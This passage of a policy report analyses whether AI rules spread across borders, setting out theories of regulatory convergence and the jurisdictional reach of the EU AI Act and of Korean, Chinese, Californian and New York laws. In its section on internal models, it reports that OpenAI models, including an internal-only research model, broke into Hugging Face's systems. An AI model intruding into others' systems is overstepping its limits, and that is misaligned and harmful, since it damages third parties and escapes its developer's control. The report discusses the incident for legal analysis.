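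The arrangement still held in October 2026, though American officials had become more suspicious of it. In February the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, told senators that Chinese auditors would be one of the main issues for the PCAOB's newly appointed board, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026). Roland's *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (2026) reported that the board's members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement. The PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China in October, watching inspections in Shanghai and meeting senior officials in Beijing (China Economic Review, *US top auditor visits China for inspections*, 2026). Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reported that this was the first mainland visit by a PCAOB head, and that the American side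 repeated that it would not lower its standards.

The PCAOB itself may be getting weaker. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) describes cuts to its staff and budget and a less assertive approach, and suggests that inspectors may be under pressure to go easy on the largest audit firms. Affiliates of those firms audit many of the biggest Chinese companies listed in New York, so American investors could lose much of what they gained from the 2022 agreement even if China doesn't withdraw any access.

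## Theories of when overlapping laws converge or split

Frontier AI is too new to have a case record like that of antitrust law, so most forecasts about it rely on general theories of how companies and governments react to foreign rules. The theories differ mainly on whose choice matters. Some focus on whether a company finds it cheaper to make one product for the whole world than several, while others focus on governments, which may refuse to defer to a foreign rule whatever companies prefer.

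### From California to Brussels

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel used the history of car exhaust rules to challenge a fear, held by many in the 1990s, that free trade would push every government towards the weakest rules. American states had already competed for company registrations by offering managers lenient corporate law, a contest that Delaware won. For car exhaust, however, federal law let California set stricter limits than the rest of the country, and carmakers met them because they could not afford to lose so many buyers. Other states could then adopt the Californian limits, and in 1990 Congress brought the national standard closer to them. German carmakers, which had already built cleaner cars for American buyers, supported tighter limits in Europe, which their French and Italian rivals would find harder to meet.

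Vogel called this the California effect. It depends on a large, rich market with strict rules, compliance costs low enough to be worth paying, and companies that gain when their competitors have to follow the same rules. If the effect holds for AI, a developer that has already paid to meet European rules will ask Washington to impose similar ones on everyone else. If such developers instead lobby at home for help in getting the European rules withdrawn, Vogel's mechanism is not working.

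In the de facto form of Anu Bradford's Brussels Effect, a company applies the EU's rule everywhere because that is cheaper than keeping separate products. This requires no lobbying and no change to other governments' laws. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* sets out five necessary conditions: the EU must have a large market, the capacity to regulate it, and especially strict rules, and the thing it regulates must be "inelastic" and non-divisible.

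Frontier AI easily meets the market size condition, since the EU has about 450 million consumers. Regulatory capacity is more doubtful. The EU has a specialised AI Office, which gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026. Two months later, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism within Europe that the Commission was enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources. Outside experts who can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities are also scarce.

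The rules must be strict enough that a company obeying them will usually satisfy other countries too. European law is the strictest on model evaluation among the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, since none outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. But *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) finds the AI Act very procedural. A company can follow a demanding procedure without changing the product it sells.

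*Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* describes inelasticity as demand that regulation hardly changes, while Crum describes it as the difficulty producers have in moving their business out of the regulated market. Rules on selling to European users are hard to escape because those users stay in Europe, but training is much easier to move. The AI Act requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold point out in *AI regulation* that it is unsettled whether that law covers training outside the EU. Developers therefore have a reason to train elsewhere.

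The remaining factor is divisibility, which in this report means how cheaply a firm can meet different rules in different markets. Bradford identifies three obstacles to it. The law may make it impossible to treat markets separately, as when one authority has prohibited a merger. Separate treatment may also be technically impossible or too expensive, and most of the argument about frontier AI concerns these two obstacles.

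The theory applies only when all five conditions hold, so refuting it would require a case in which companies faced all five and still kept separate products. A European rule that fails to spread does not refute it if the product was easy to divide. But if supporters decide whether a product was divisible only after seeing what companies did, the theory becomes impossible to test.

### Two early forecasts

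In 2022, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied Bradford's reasoning to the proposed AI Act. They thought companies were particularly likely to apply European rules worldwide to medical devices, some systems for managing workers, and certain legal software. They thought this was less likely for credit scoring and many government uses, where markets are more regional. They considered the rules on risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity the most likely to spread.

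The Commission's original proposal did not class large general-purpose models, then usually called foundation models, as high-risk. Siegmann and Anderljung thought European rules might still affect these models through their developers' customers. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, developers might want products built on their models to satisfy certain EU requirements by default. A hospital software company, for example, would prefer a model that already came with the test results its European regulator wanted. The summary also says that other legislatures were likely to imitate the EU's rules.

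Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, also from 2022, predicted that the law would have only a limited Brussels Effect. Crum's summary of the argument emphasizes differences among companies, some of which could avoid the requirements, separate their European operations, or lobby successfully against strict enforcement. Both forecasts predate ChatGPT and the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, so neither could examine the duties that now matter most to frontier developers.

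The prediction about legislatures is easier to check, and so far it looks overstated. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that Peru had copied the European approach and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. That may understate the AI Act's influence. Schwab and colleagues found that South Korea, like the EU, uses a computing threshold to decide which models its law covers, and that draft laws in Kenya and Nigeria contain some of the most demanding duties in the sample for AI providers. But similar provisions can have a common source other than Brussels, and the Kenyan and Nigerian bills have not yet passed. Slow copying weakens the case for a de jure effect, but a wave of binding laws that took a different approach to powerful models would be clearer evidence against it.

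Copying the EU's AI Act would not necessarily make AI safer. Almada and Radu (2024) argue in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that the Act tries to protect fundamental rights with a form of law designed for product safety. In Crum's summary of their argument, that form is too limited for the purpose, and countries that copied the Act would also copy this limitation.

### Does the safeguard travel, or only the paperwork?

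Joel Christoph, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, argued in April 2026 that companies can vary their compliance with AI rules by jurisdiction in a way they could not with the GDPR. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument, the GDPR made companies rebuild their systems for storing personal data and recording consent, and after that, keeping weaker systems for other countries made no economic sense. But an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the accompanying documents, such as risk assessments and disclosures. Once it has paid to build the model, which is the expensive part, it can give European customers full documentation and everyone else the minimum at little extra cost.

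Iradukunda, writing in October 2025 for the ILINA Program, an AI safety research group in Nairobi, reached the opposite conclusion about the EU's Code of Practice. The Commission published this voluntary code in July 2025 to help developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. According to Schwab and colleagues, Iradukunda argued that developers that sign the Code would follow it worldwide, because its safety measures all apply to the model itself and customising a model for each market would cost too much.

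Their disagreement is narrower than it looks, since Christoph makes an exception for frontier models. His reason is that reducing these models' risks may eventually require changing the models themselves, and he thinks European rules could shape those changes if the EU specified them early enough. The remaining question for frontier developers is how much of what Europe now asks for involves changing the model itself.

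CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code's chapter on safety and security as the EU's clearest statement of how it expects developers to test and secure frontier models. Those activities differ in how easily a company can confine them to one market. Protecting a model from theft covers every customer, because a thief can use a stolen model in any country. A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities can use the results everywhere, even if it reports them only to Brussels. If it trains a model to refuse certain requests, it can't easily limit the refusals to one region without maintaining a second version. But it can fairly easily switch off a separate filter, which blocks dangerous questions before they reach the model, country by country. Iradukunda's claim is therefore strongest for security and trained behaviour, and weakest for filters.

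A hypothetical developer sells one model in State A, which has strict rules, and in State B, which does not. Complying with A's rules inside A costs the same whatever the developer does in B, so the developer compares only the yearly cost of keeping two standards with the yearly cost of applying A's rules in B as well.

| Illustrative rule in State A | Cost of keeping two standards | Cost of applying the rule in B too | Cheapest lawful choice |
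|---|---|---|---|
| Write a detailed risk report | €1 million | €10 million | Report only in A |
| Train the model to refuse help with attacks on power grids | €40 million | €15 million | One safer model everywhere |
| The same safeguard, but B forbids it | €40 million | Unlawful | Two models, or leave one market |

The developer submits the report only in A because a separate file costs almost nothing, while giving the same report to B would require more legal review and disclose information that competitors could use. It applies the safeguard in both places because a second model would cost €40 million in training, testing and servers, while applying the safeguard in B loses €15 million in sales to customers who dislike the refusals. If those lost sales rose above €40 million, the developer would split its product even though B had no rule on the subject.

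In the last row, B has banned the sale of models that refuse requests lawful there, so no single version is legal in both states. The developer will pay €40 million for a second model if it earns €500 million a year in A, but will leave A if it earns only €30 million there. This is fragmentation but not yet a true conflict, because a company with two models can obey both laws. A true conflict would arise if A required the safeguard in every copy sold anywhere, or if the developer published the model for free download and could not control which version people used in which country.

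Regulators can change the first row. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026), published six weeks before his argument about divisibility, urges the EU to write a standard format for evaluation reports that other regulators could also use. Each report would state which version the evaluators tested, how much access they had, and which hazards they looked for. Without a shared format, a developer might have to prepare five different packages. Suppose State B starts to demand its own report, at a cost of €12 million, but will accept State A's instead. Sending A's report to both states for €10 million is now cheaper, so the developer would use A's paperwork in both.

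Observers could settle much of this dispute by comparing what the same company sells in different countries. If a signatory of the Code sold Europeans a model with the required safeguards and sold customers elsewhere a version without them, Iradukunda would be wrong about the cost of customising. If companies supplied full European documentation to countries that had not asked for it, Christoph would have overestimated how readily companies divide their documentation by country.

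### When the great powers disagree

Daniel Drezner, in *All Politics Is Global* (2007), gives companies a much smaller part. He argues that effective global rules depend on agreement among the great powers, by which he means governments with very large internal markets, chiefly the United States and the EU when he wrote. Each prefers rules close to those it already has, because changing them is expensive for its own companies and voters. If the great powers agree, they can use access to their markets to bring others along. If they do not, no number of smaller states or campaign groups can make a common standard work. Drezner sorts the results by whether the great powers agree with each other and whether other states share their aims:

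| | Other states mostly share their aims | Other states object |
|---|---|---|
| Great powers agree | Harmonized standards | Club standards |
| Great powers disagree | Rival standards | Sham standards |

The internet's technical protocols are an example of harmonized standards. With club standards, the great powers write rules in a small body they control and press everyone else to follow them, as they did with money laundering. With rival standards, each great power recruits allies for its own approach, as the United States and the EU did over genetically modified food. With sham standards, governments sign agreements they don't intend to enforce.

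AI now looks most like a case of rival standards, with China as a third great power. Mok's *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* describes two competing plans from July 2025. The United States offers to export a complete set of AI technology to countries willing to join "America's AI alliance". China promises to share technology and wants the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, to lead on standards. Mok adds that many other countries want their own language models and national AI companies, which makes them less willing to simply accept European rules.

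At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China and all the EU's member states supported a joint statement that the United States and Britain declined to sign. In autumn 2026, according to Uuk, the EU backed a proposal by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries had also signed the proposal. President Trump has dismissed the existential risks of AI as a "hoax". Drezner's theory implies that such a body will achieve little while the United States opposes it. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that by late November the EU was looking to a global deal after the American midterm elections, which suggests that European officials also think they need the United States.

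The GDPR is hard to reconcile with Drezner's theory. The American and European governments did not agree on a common privacy law, yet many multinational companies applied their European compliance practices in other countries. He could answer that the American government did not care enough to stop them. The theory would fail more clearly if developers adopted a common safety standard worldwide despite determined American government opposition, or if the great powers agreed on a standard and still could not make it work.

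### The regulatory game

Lancieri and colleagues combine the two kinds of theory in a game that companies and governments play in turns. A government first decides whether to regulate activity on its own territory. Companies then comply, withdraw, or evade the rules by moving an activity to a country with lighter ones while still serving the original customers. Google, for example, scanned books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence in copyright law, and offered the resulting service to Europeans too. The government then decides whether to tolerate the evasion or extend its law abroad. Congress extended American law in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, after a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe.

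With only one government, the game can end in no regulation, full compliance, a mixture of compliance and evasion, or withdrawal. Other governments complicate the game because companies can reward a country for keeping its rules light, as technology companies did by bringing well-paid jobs to Ireland. Governments that see themselves as competing over a technology may also write rules to hold back foreign suppliers. Each new law that reaches abroad adds to the cost of working out which rules apply, adapting products, and running regional versions of a service.

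The game has four possible outcomes, depending on how far governments' preferences differ and how much companies lose by selling different versions of their products in different jurisdictions. Local regimes can coexist when adaptation is cheap, as in consumer protection, where the same goods come with different warranties. When separate versions are expensive and governments' aims are close enough, governments may harmonize their rules, as happened in antitrust. If they cannot agree, companies may adopt the strictest rule everywhere, which is known as the Brussels Effect. The fourth outcome is fragmentation, in which governments insist on their own rules whatever the consequences, as many do over online content.

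Their example of the Brussels Effect is Apple, which put USB-C sockets on all its new iPhones after the EU required them in Europe. No other government cared much whether Apple kept its older Lightning connector. Bradford's five conditions do not cover whether other governments object. A company can apply a European rule worldwide only if other governments let it, and a government that objects strongly enough can pass a law like State B's.

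Lancieri and colleagues expect governments to care a great deal about AI because they increasingly treat it as a matter of national security. The researchers predict fragmentation, with occasional bursts of cooperation when the drawbacks of fragmentation become too great. Training a frontier model requires enormous scale, so models confined to smaller markets would be worse or more expensive. Groups of friendly countries might therefore align some of their rules. The researchers suggest that the United States and Europe might do so partly to isolate China. The transatlantic disputes of 2026 make this less likely in the near term.

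The prediction of "fragmentation with occasional cooperation" is hard to disprove because it could describe almost any outcome short of a world government. It would still be wrong if most large states adopted common binding rules for frontier models, or if European rules became the worldwide norm. Lancieri and colleagues write that broad agreement could follow from a growing consensus that AI threatens humanity enough to justify safeguards like those for nuclear weapons. They saw no such consensus in 2025. The Finnish and Norwegian proposal is a small move towards one, but it does not include the United States, where most frontier developers are based.

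### Leverage that wears out

The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, agrees with Iradukunda that developers cannot realistically build wholly separate products for Europe, but he still expects European leverage to fail. He argues that using a consumer market to change conduct abroad works best the first time, when officials can settle the law's details quietly and companies build their systems around it before anyone important objects. He thinks this explains the GDPR's success, and that opponents organise earlier against each further law.

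AI regulation no longer escapes notice, because governments see the technology as vital to their economies and security, and Washington watches closely for foreign rules on American companies. Leicht thinks the safety chapter of the Code of Practice implements the Act's duties effectively. But he expects that whenever a requirement becomes truly burdensome, a developer will ask the American government for help and Europe will back down for fear of retaliation. Developers would keep filing reports while the burdensome duties lapsed, which is a partial form of neutralization.

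Crum reports that pressure from the United States and from European companies had led the Commission to consider pausing parts of the Act in 2025, which fits Leicht's account. Leicht's history of the GDPR is less convincing. Members of the European Parliament proposed nearly 4,000 amendments to it, and American companies lobbied hard against it for years, so its opponents knew about it in time to fight it. The difference today may have more to do with how far Washington is willing to go for its companies. The clearest evidence against Leicht would be a European order that forced an American developer to make an expensive change and survived American pressure. A demand for information would cost a developer too little to test his argument.

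### Learning from one another

Crum borrows the idea of "experimentalist governance" from Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin. In this model, several governments face a common problem, none of them knows which policy works best, and nobody is in charge. Each tries its own approach, watches the others and copies what seems useful. Their rules may converge over time on whatever proves effective, but can stay different where circumstances differ. The EU would both influence other countries and learn from them, so Crum doubts that overlapping laws are best understood as a contest over whose rules win.

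Crum gives several reasons why AI suits this model better than privacy did. Legislators writing privacy law could build on decades of earlier rules, while the risks of AI are much less certain. Companies also need regulation to some extent, because customers may not trust AI products on a developer's word alone. The AI Act leaves a lot open, which makes sense if its drafters expected to revise it. Crum also argues that the AI market need not be as concentrated as the internet economy. That may be true of the thousands of companies that build applications, but only a handful train frontier models.

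Mutual learning requires governments to see the results of each other's experiments, but private companies own much of the relevant information about frontier models. It is also slow, and will come too late if a dangerous ability appears in a new model before regulators have shared their findings on the last one. Governments would also need similar goals, and Crum's examples of American hostility to European digital rules suggest that they often lack them.

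His theory is compatible with both convergence and lasting differences, so neither outcome alone can refute it. Evidence against it would have to come from how the rules change. If governments kept copying the EU while the EU adopted nothing from them, that would support Bradford instead. If governments ignored good evidence from abroad and changed their rules only under threat of trade retaliation, Drezner or Leicht would have the better explanation.

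## The texts of AI laws: whom they reach

All of these theories assume that a foreign rule applies to the developer. Whether it does depends on a few clauses that differ a lot from law to law. The EU and China mostly regulate the supply of AI to people on their own territory. South Korea regulates acts abroad that affect its market or users. California regulates anyone who trains a large enough model, though most of those companies have their headquarters there. None of these laws depends on where a company is incorporated, so they make almost no use of nationality, an accepted basis for jurisdiction.

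### Supplying a model in Europe

The EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models through a single trigger, which is placing them on the market in the Union. *Article 2 Scope* reproduces the clause as amended in 2026, which covers providers that do this, wherever they are located. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the Union for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge.

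The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for these providers give examples of placing a model on the market, such as selling access through a programming interface, uploading the model for download, and building it into a chatbot or phone app. A Californian developer that sells access to customers in France is therefore covered, even without an office in Europe. The clause depends on market access, much like the tests in *Wood Pulp* and *Morrison*, which depended on where sales took place.

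Indirect sales are harder to classify. Suppose the Californian developer licenses its model to a Brazilian software company, which builds it into an app and sells the app in Portugal. Under the guidelines, the model is then on the EU market and the developer is its provider, unless the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use there. If the developer has excluded them, the Brazilian company becomes the provider and must meet a provider's duties for a model it did not train and may know little about. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* advises American developers that want to stay outside the Act to write this exclusion into their contracts.

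That gives developers an easy way to shed responsibility while their models still reach Europeans. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) call conduct "avoision" when it obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose, and they include distancing a model from the EU market. They compare this to seed producers who responded to European rules on genetically modified crops by altering plants with radiation and chemicals, methods the rules did not cover. The largest developers have limited reason to do this, because they want to sell to Europeans directly.

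A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a general-purpose model on the market there. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy, and answers the Commission's questions. Providers of free, open-source models need no representative unless the model carries systemic risk. Freshfields notes that the Act's duties for importers and distributors apply only to AI systems, not to general-purpose models, so the representative may be the only party in Europe with duties concerning a foreign model. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) warns that the representative must do more than act as a mailbox. The Act's fines for breaches of the model rules fall on the provider, so appointing a representative does not give the Commission any money to seize.

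### The European threshold and the copyright duty

The presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 training operations can affect a developer before its model is finished. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold. The Commission says companies should estimate the total before the main training run starts, since they allocate computing power in advance. A developer could therefore have to notify the Commission about a training run that has barely begun in Texas.

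The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it has to prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot use its safeguards as proof, because the Commission treats them only as a way of managing the risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of the most advanced models. That power may matter more in future, because a small model trained on a large one's outputs can learn many of its abilities. Slaughter and May points out that the computing power used to train the large model does not count towards the small one's total.

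The duty to have a copyright policy reaches furthest into what companies do abroad. Under Article 53, the policy must include a way to respect copyright owners' opt-outs from data mining. Recital 106, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that this applies wherever the training took place, so that nobody gains an advantage by training under laxer rules.

Copyright law normally applies only within a country's borders, so the drafters attached the duty to the later sale. A developer may have lawfully copied French novels in California to train a model, but if it wants to sell that model in France, it should have respected French authors' opt-outs. A recital can guide a court's reading of a law but cannot create a duty by itself, and Article 53 mentions only compliance with Union law. It is unsettled whether that law covers training abroad, so a court could still side with a developer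 whose policy left such training out, despite the drafters' clear intention.

### Where the output ends up

The Act also covers providers and users of AI systems who are outside the EU "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". AI systems are products, such as chatbots or recruitment tools, that may contain a general-purpose model. The clause is meant to stop a European company from sending data to a contractor abroad, having an unregulated system process it there, and using the results at home (Recital 22).

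The clause covers much more than that trick. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024) notes that the recital refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while the article does not mention intention. It contrasts this with the GDPR, which covers foreign companies only if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. In Slaughter and May's example, a single piece of AI-generated content made in India and shared on social media in Europe could bring the system's provider under the Act.

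Read literally, this is an effects test without the limits that antitrust judges added. Learned Hand required intent in *Alcoa*, and the Court of Justice requires foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in competition cases. The Commission has started to add its own limit, stating in its transparency guidelines that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use should not be enough on its own for the law to apply. Slaughter and May asks how a provider would prove that a use was unauthorised, since other Commission guidance suggests that a ban in the terms of use may not suffice. European judges would probably read the recital's reference to intention into the article, because the literal text would cover a large share of the internet.

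The output clause does not mention general-purpose models, so a frontier model does not fall under the Act merely because someone in the EU reads its output. But most frontier developers also sell their own chatbots and agents, which are AI systems and so can be covered by the clause. The clause will matter more once the duties for high-risk systems apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

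### What the Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Martino Lena (2026) sets out the three main powers in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*. Article 91 lets the Office demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate models itself. Article 93 lets it request corrective measures, including restricting a model's availability, withdrawing it from the market or recalling it.

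To evaluate a model, the Office can ask for access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Its experts in Brussels can then test a model running on servers in Oregon, but only if the company grants access. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that providers risk a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if they refuse access, ignore a request for documents or measures, or break the underlying rules. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

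With some exceptions, the 2026 amendments gave the AI Office a different set of powers over AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. The Office can carry out remote and on-site inspections, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, and national authorities must help it if a company resists. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. A company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion averages €100 million a day, so it could owe up to €5 million for each day it resisted.

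Inspectors may enter only premises "located in the Union". They could visit a developer's office in Dublin but not its headquarters in San Francisco, in line with the rule from *Lotus* that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory without permission. They may examine data stored on any medium, but that wording does not settle whether they can make someone in Dublin open files held on a server in California. The American CLOUD Act arose from the reverse situation, a dispute over whether American authorities could make Microsoft hand over emails stored in Ireland.

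### Models that never leave the company

Developers use some of their most capable models internally for months before release, and may never release others. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such a model.

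The case that the Act does not cover purely internal use relies on the Act's wording. Article 2 applies to AI systems that a company places on the market or "puts into service", but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. In Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), Zhang Ying argues that these provisions leave a structural gap, because the drafters imagined a finished product and the dangerous behaviour came earlier. Weil also concludes that the Act generally does not apply to such use.

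Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for dangerous behaviour, makes the case for coverage. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, finds his most persuasive route through AI systems:

1. Employees seldom use a bare model. The company builds it into a system, such as a coding agent with access to files and permission to run programs.
2. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's "own use in the Union".
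3. Under recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.

The third step is the weakest, because it uses a recital to widen an article that seems to exclude internal models. The same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission infers the converse in its guidelines, treating a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for processes that are essential for a product or service, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

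A frontier developer that relies on an internal model to write its commercial software or train its next product could easily meet the first of those conditions. If the courts accept the Commission's view, internal models will not always be exempt. The courts have not yet ruled on it, and nobody knows how strictly they would interpret "essential".

Even then, a European connection would be necessary. Pistillo describes two possible connections besides a release in Europe. Employees in an EU office might use the internal system, or a team in California might run it and send the results to colleagues in Europe who use them. A developer could avoid both by preventing its European staff from using the model or its results. This would be inconvenient but much cheaper than giving up European customers, so the threat of market exclusion gives the EU little influence over a model the company does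 not plan to sell there.

One research exemption covers models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call it narrow, and a system that also reviews contracts or answers customers would not qualify. A model that only automates AI research is a harder case, because a company could call that science even though it expects to profit from the results.

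Another exemption covers research, testing and development before a product reaches the market or enters service, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Hugging Face intrusion took place in real-world conditions, but OpenAI did not plan it as a real-world test, so the exception does not clearly apply. An effects test like the one in European competition law would avoid this problem because it would depend on where the harm occurred, not on whether anyone had released the model.

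The rules are clearer for models that a company intends to sell in Europe. Their providers must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development. The dispute matters mainly for models that a company keeps for itself, or for the period before it decides to sell a model.

California's law is clearer than the AI Act on internal use, since it expressly covers catastrophic risks from a large developer's internal use of its frontier models. Kwon and Casper still find it vague, because some duties depend on whether a company uses a model "extensively", which the statute does not define. Huxiu reports that an Illinois AI safety law lists development among its triggers, although its main disclosure duties start at deployment. For a model used only inside a developer's San Francisco office, state law is a much more reliable source of duties than the AI Act.

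### South Korea's effects clause

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. Article 4 applies it to acts abroad that affect the Korean market or users in Korea. This is an effects test, but unlike the US Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982, it does not require the effect to be direct, substantial or reasonably foreseeable.

Korean courts may read those words into the AI law themselves. Korea's competition law also covers conduct abroad that affects the domestic market. In a 2014 case about airlines that had fixed air cargo surcharges, the Supreme Court ruled that the effect must be direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable, because almost any foreign conduct could have some influence on Korea. Judges could easily apply the same reasoning to AI.

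The Act also imposes its duties only on "AI business operators", meaning companies that develop AI and provide it to others, or that use such AI in their own products and services. A foreign company that develops a model and keeps it entirely to itself therefore seems to have no duties under the Act, even if the model harms someone in Seoul. The Act's reach clause is broader than the EU's trigger for models, but this definition narrows the difference.

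The special safety duties apply to systems whose training used at least 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. The system must also meet criteria about how advanced its technology is and how seriously its risks could affect people's lives, safety and rights. Few models qualify. The duty to appoint a domestic representative depends on business size instead. A company without an address or office in Korea must appoint one if, in the previous year, it had any of the following:

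- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won, roughly $700 million;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won, roughly $7 million;
- an average of at least 1 million Korean users a day over the last three months.

If the representative breaks certain duties, the law treats the company as having broken them. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. A company can be fined for failing to appoint a representative, failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, or disobeying an order from the science ministry to stop or correct a violation. A company that neglects the safety duties can be fined only if it then disobeys such an order.

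### Services offered into China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, sound or video for the public in mainland China. As in Europe, the rules apply to anyone entering the market, so they also cover foreign companies that offer such services to people in China. The Measures exempt companies and institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese developer that served only users abroad would therefore have no obligations under them.

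Under Article 20, if a service provided from abroad breaks Chinese law, the internet regulator notifies the relevant bodies to take "technical measures and other necessary measures", which in practice means blocking it. There is no computing threshold, and foreign providers do not have to appoint a representative. The authorities have less need of one because they can cut off a service from inside the network.

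A separate Chinese law, the amended Cybersecurity Law, applies to conduct abroad based on its effects in China. Since January 2026 it has held foreign organisations and individuals liable for activities that endanger China's cybersecurity, and it lets the authorities freeze their assets if the consequences are serious. An American model that broke into a Chinese network could expose its developer to this law even if the developer had never sold anything in China. Protection of the state, another recognised basis for jurisdiction, would also support this provision. Among these countries' laws, this one comes closest to regulating an escaped model by the harm it does, although the Chinese legislature did not write it for that purpose.

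### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, by Fine, explains that the law covers "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. According to Freshfields, only the state's attorney general can sue for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

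The definition does not mention California. This hardly matters for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because a state is not acting extraterritorially when it regulates companies headquartered there. For a developer in Paris or Hangzhou, courts would have to decide what connection to California the law requires. California's Supreme Court presumes that state statutes do not apply to conduct outside the state unless the legislature clearly meant them to, so a judge would probably look for customers or operations in California.

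New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to SB 53, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Kwon and Casper note that, unlike SB 53, the Act requires developers to register, which helps officials find them, and limits its scope to New York. It applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. This test combines territory with market access, and a popular model will meet it as soon as New Yorkers use the model.

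An American state, unlike a national government, also has to respect constitutional limits on its reach. The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce between the states, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against or unduly burden that commerce. Pork producers relied on this principle in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) to challenge California's ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. Nearly all of California's pork came from other states, so the ban effectively regulated how farmers in states such as Iowa kept their animals.

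The US Supreme Court upheld the ban, and all nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it controls business outside the state. Companies that choose to sell in a state must normally obey its laws. The EU's copyright duty follows similar logic, since it sets conditions for selling a product in the EU that cover how the company made it abroad. The ruling should protect SB 53 from most complaints that it reaches too far, especially since publishing a safety plan costs a large developer far less than new barns cost a farmer.

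The Court left some limits in place, distinguishing laws that directly regulate transactions outside the state by people with no connection to it. California could not safely apply SB 53 to a developer that trained a model in Texas and sold nothing to Californians. A California court could also hear a case against a developer only if the developer had enough contact with the state, which regular sales to Californians would usually establish.

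Foreign developers have one more possible defence. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down a Californian law that required insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe before and during the Nazi period, because the law interfered with the president's diplomacy over claims from that time. If the federal government made an agreement with China or the EU about supervising AI companies, a developer could argue that California's demands interfered with it.

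### Penalties and the means to collect them

The table sets out the main terms of each law, with the basis for its reach in the second column.

| Law | Trigger and basis | Threshold | Local agent | Highest penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Market access: placing a model on the EU market | 10^25 operations for presumed systemic risk | Required for most non-EU providers | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
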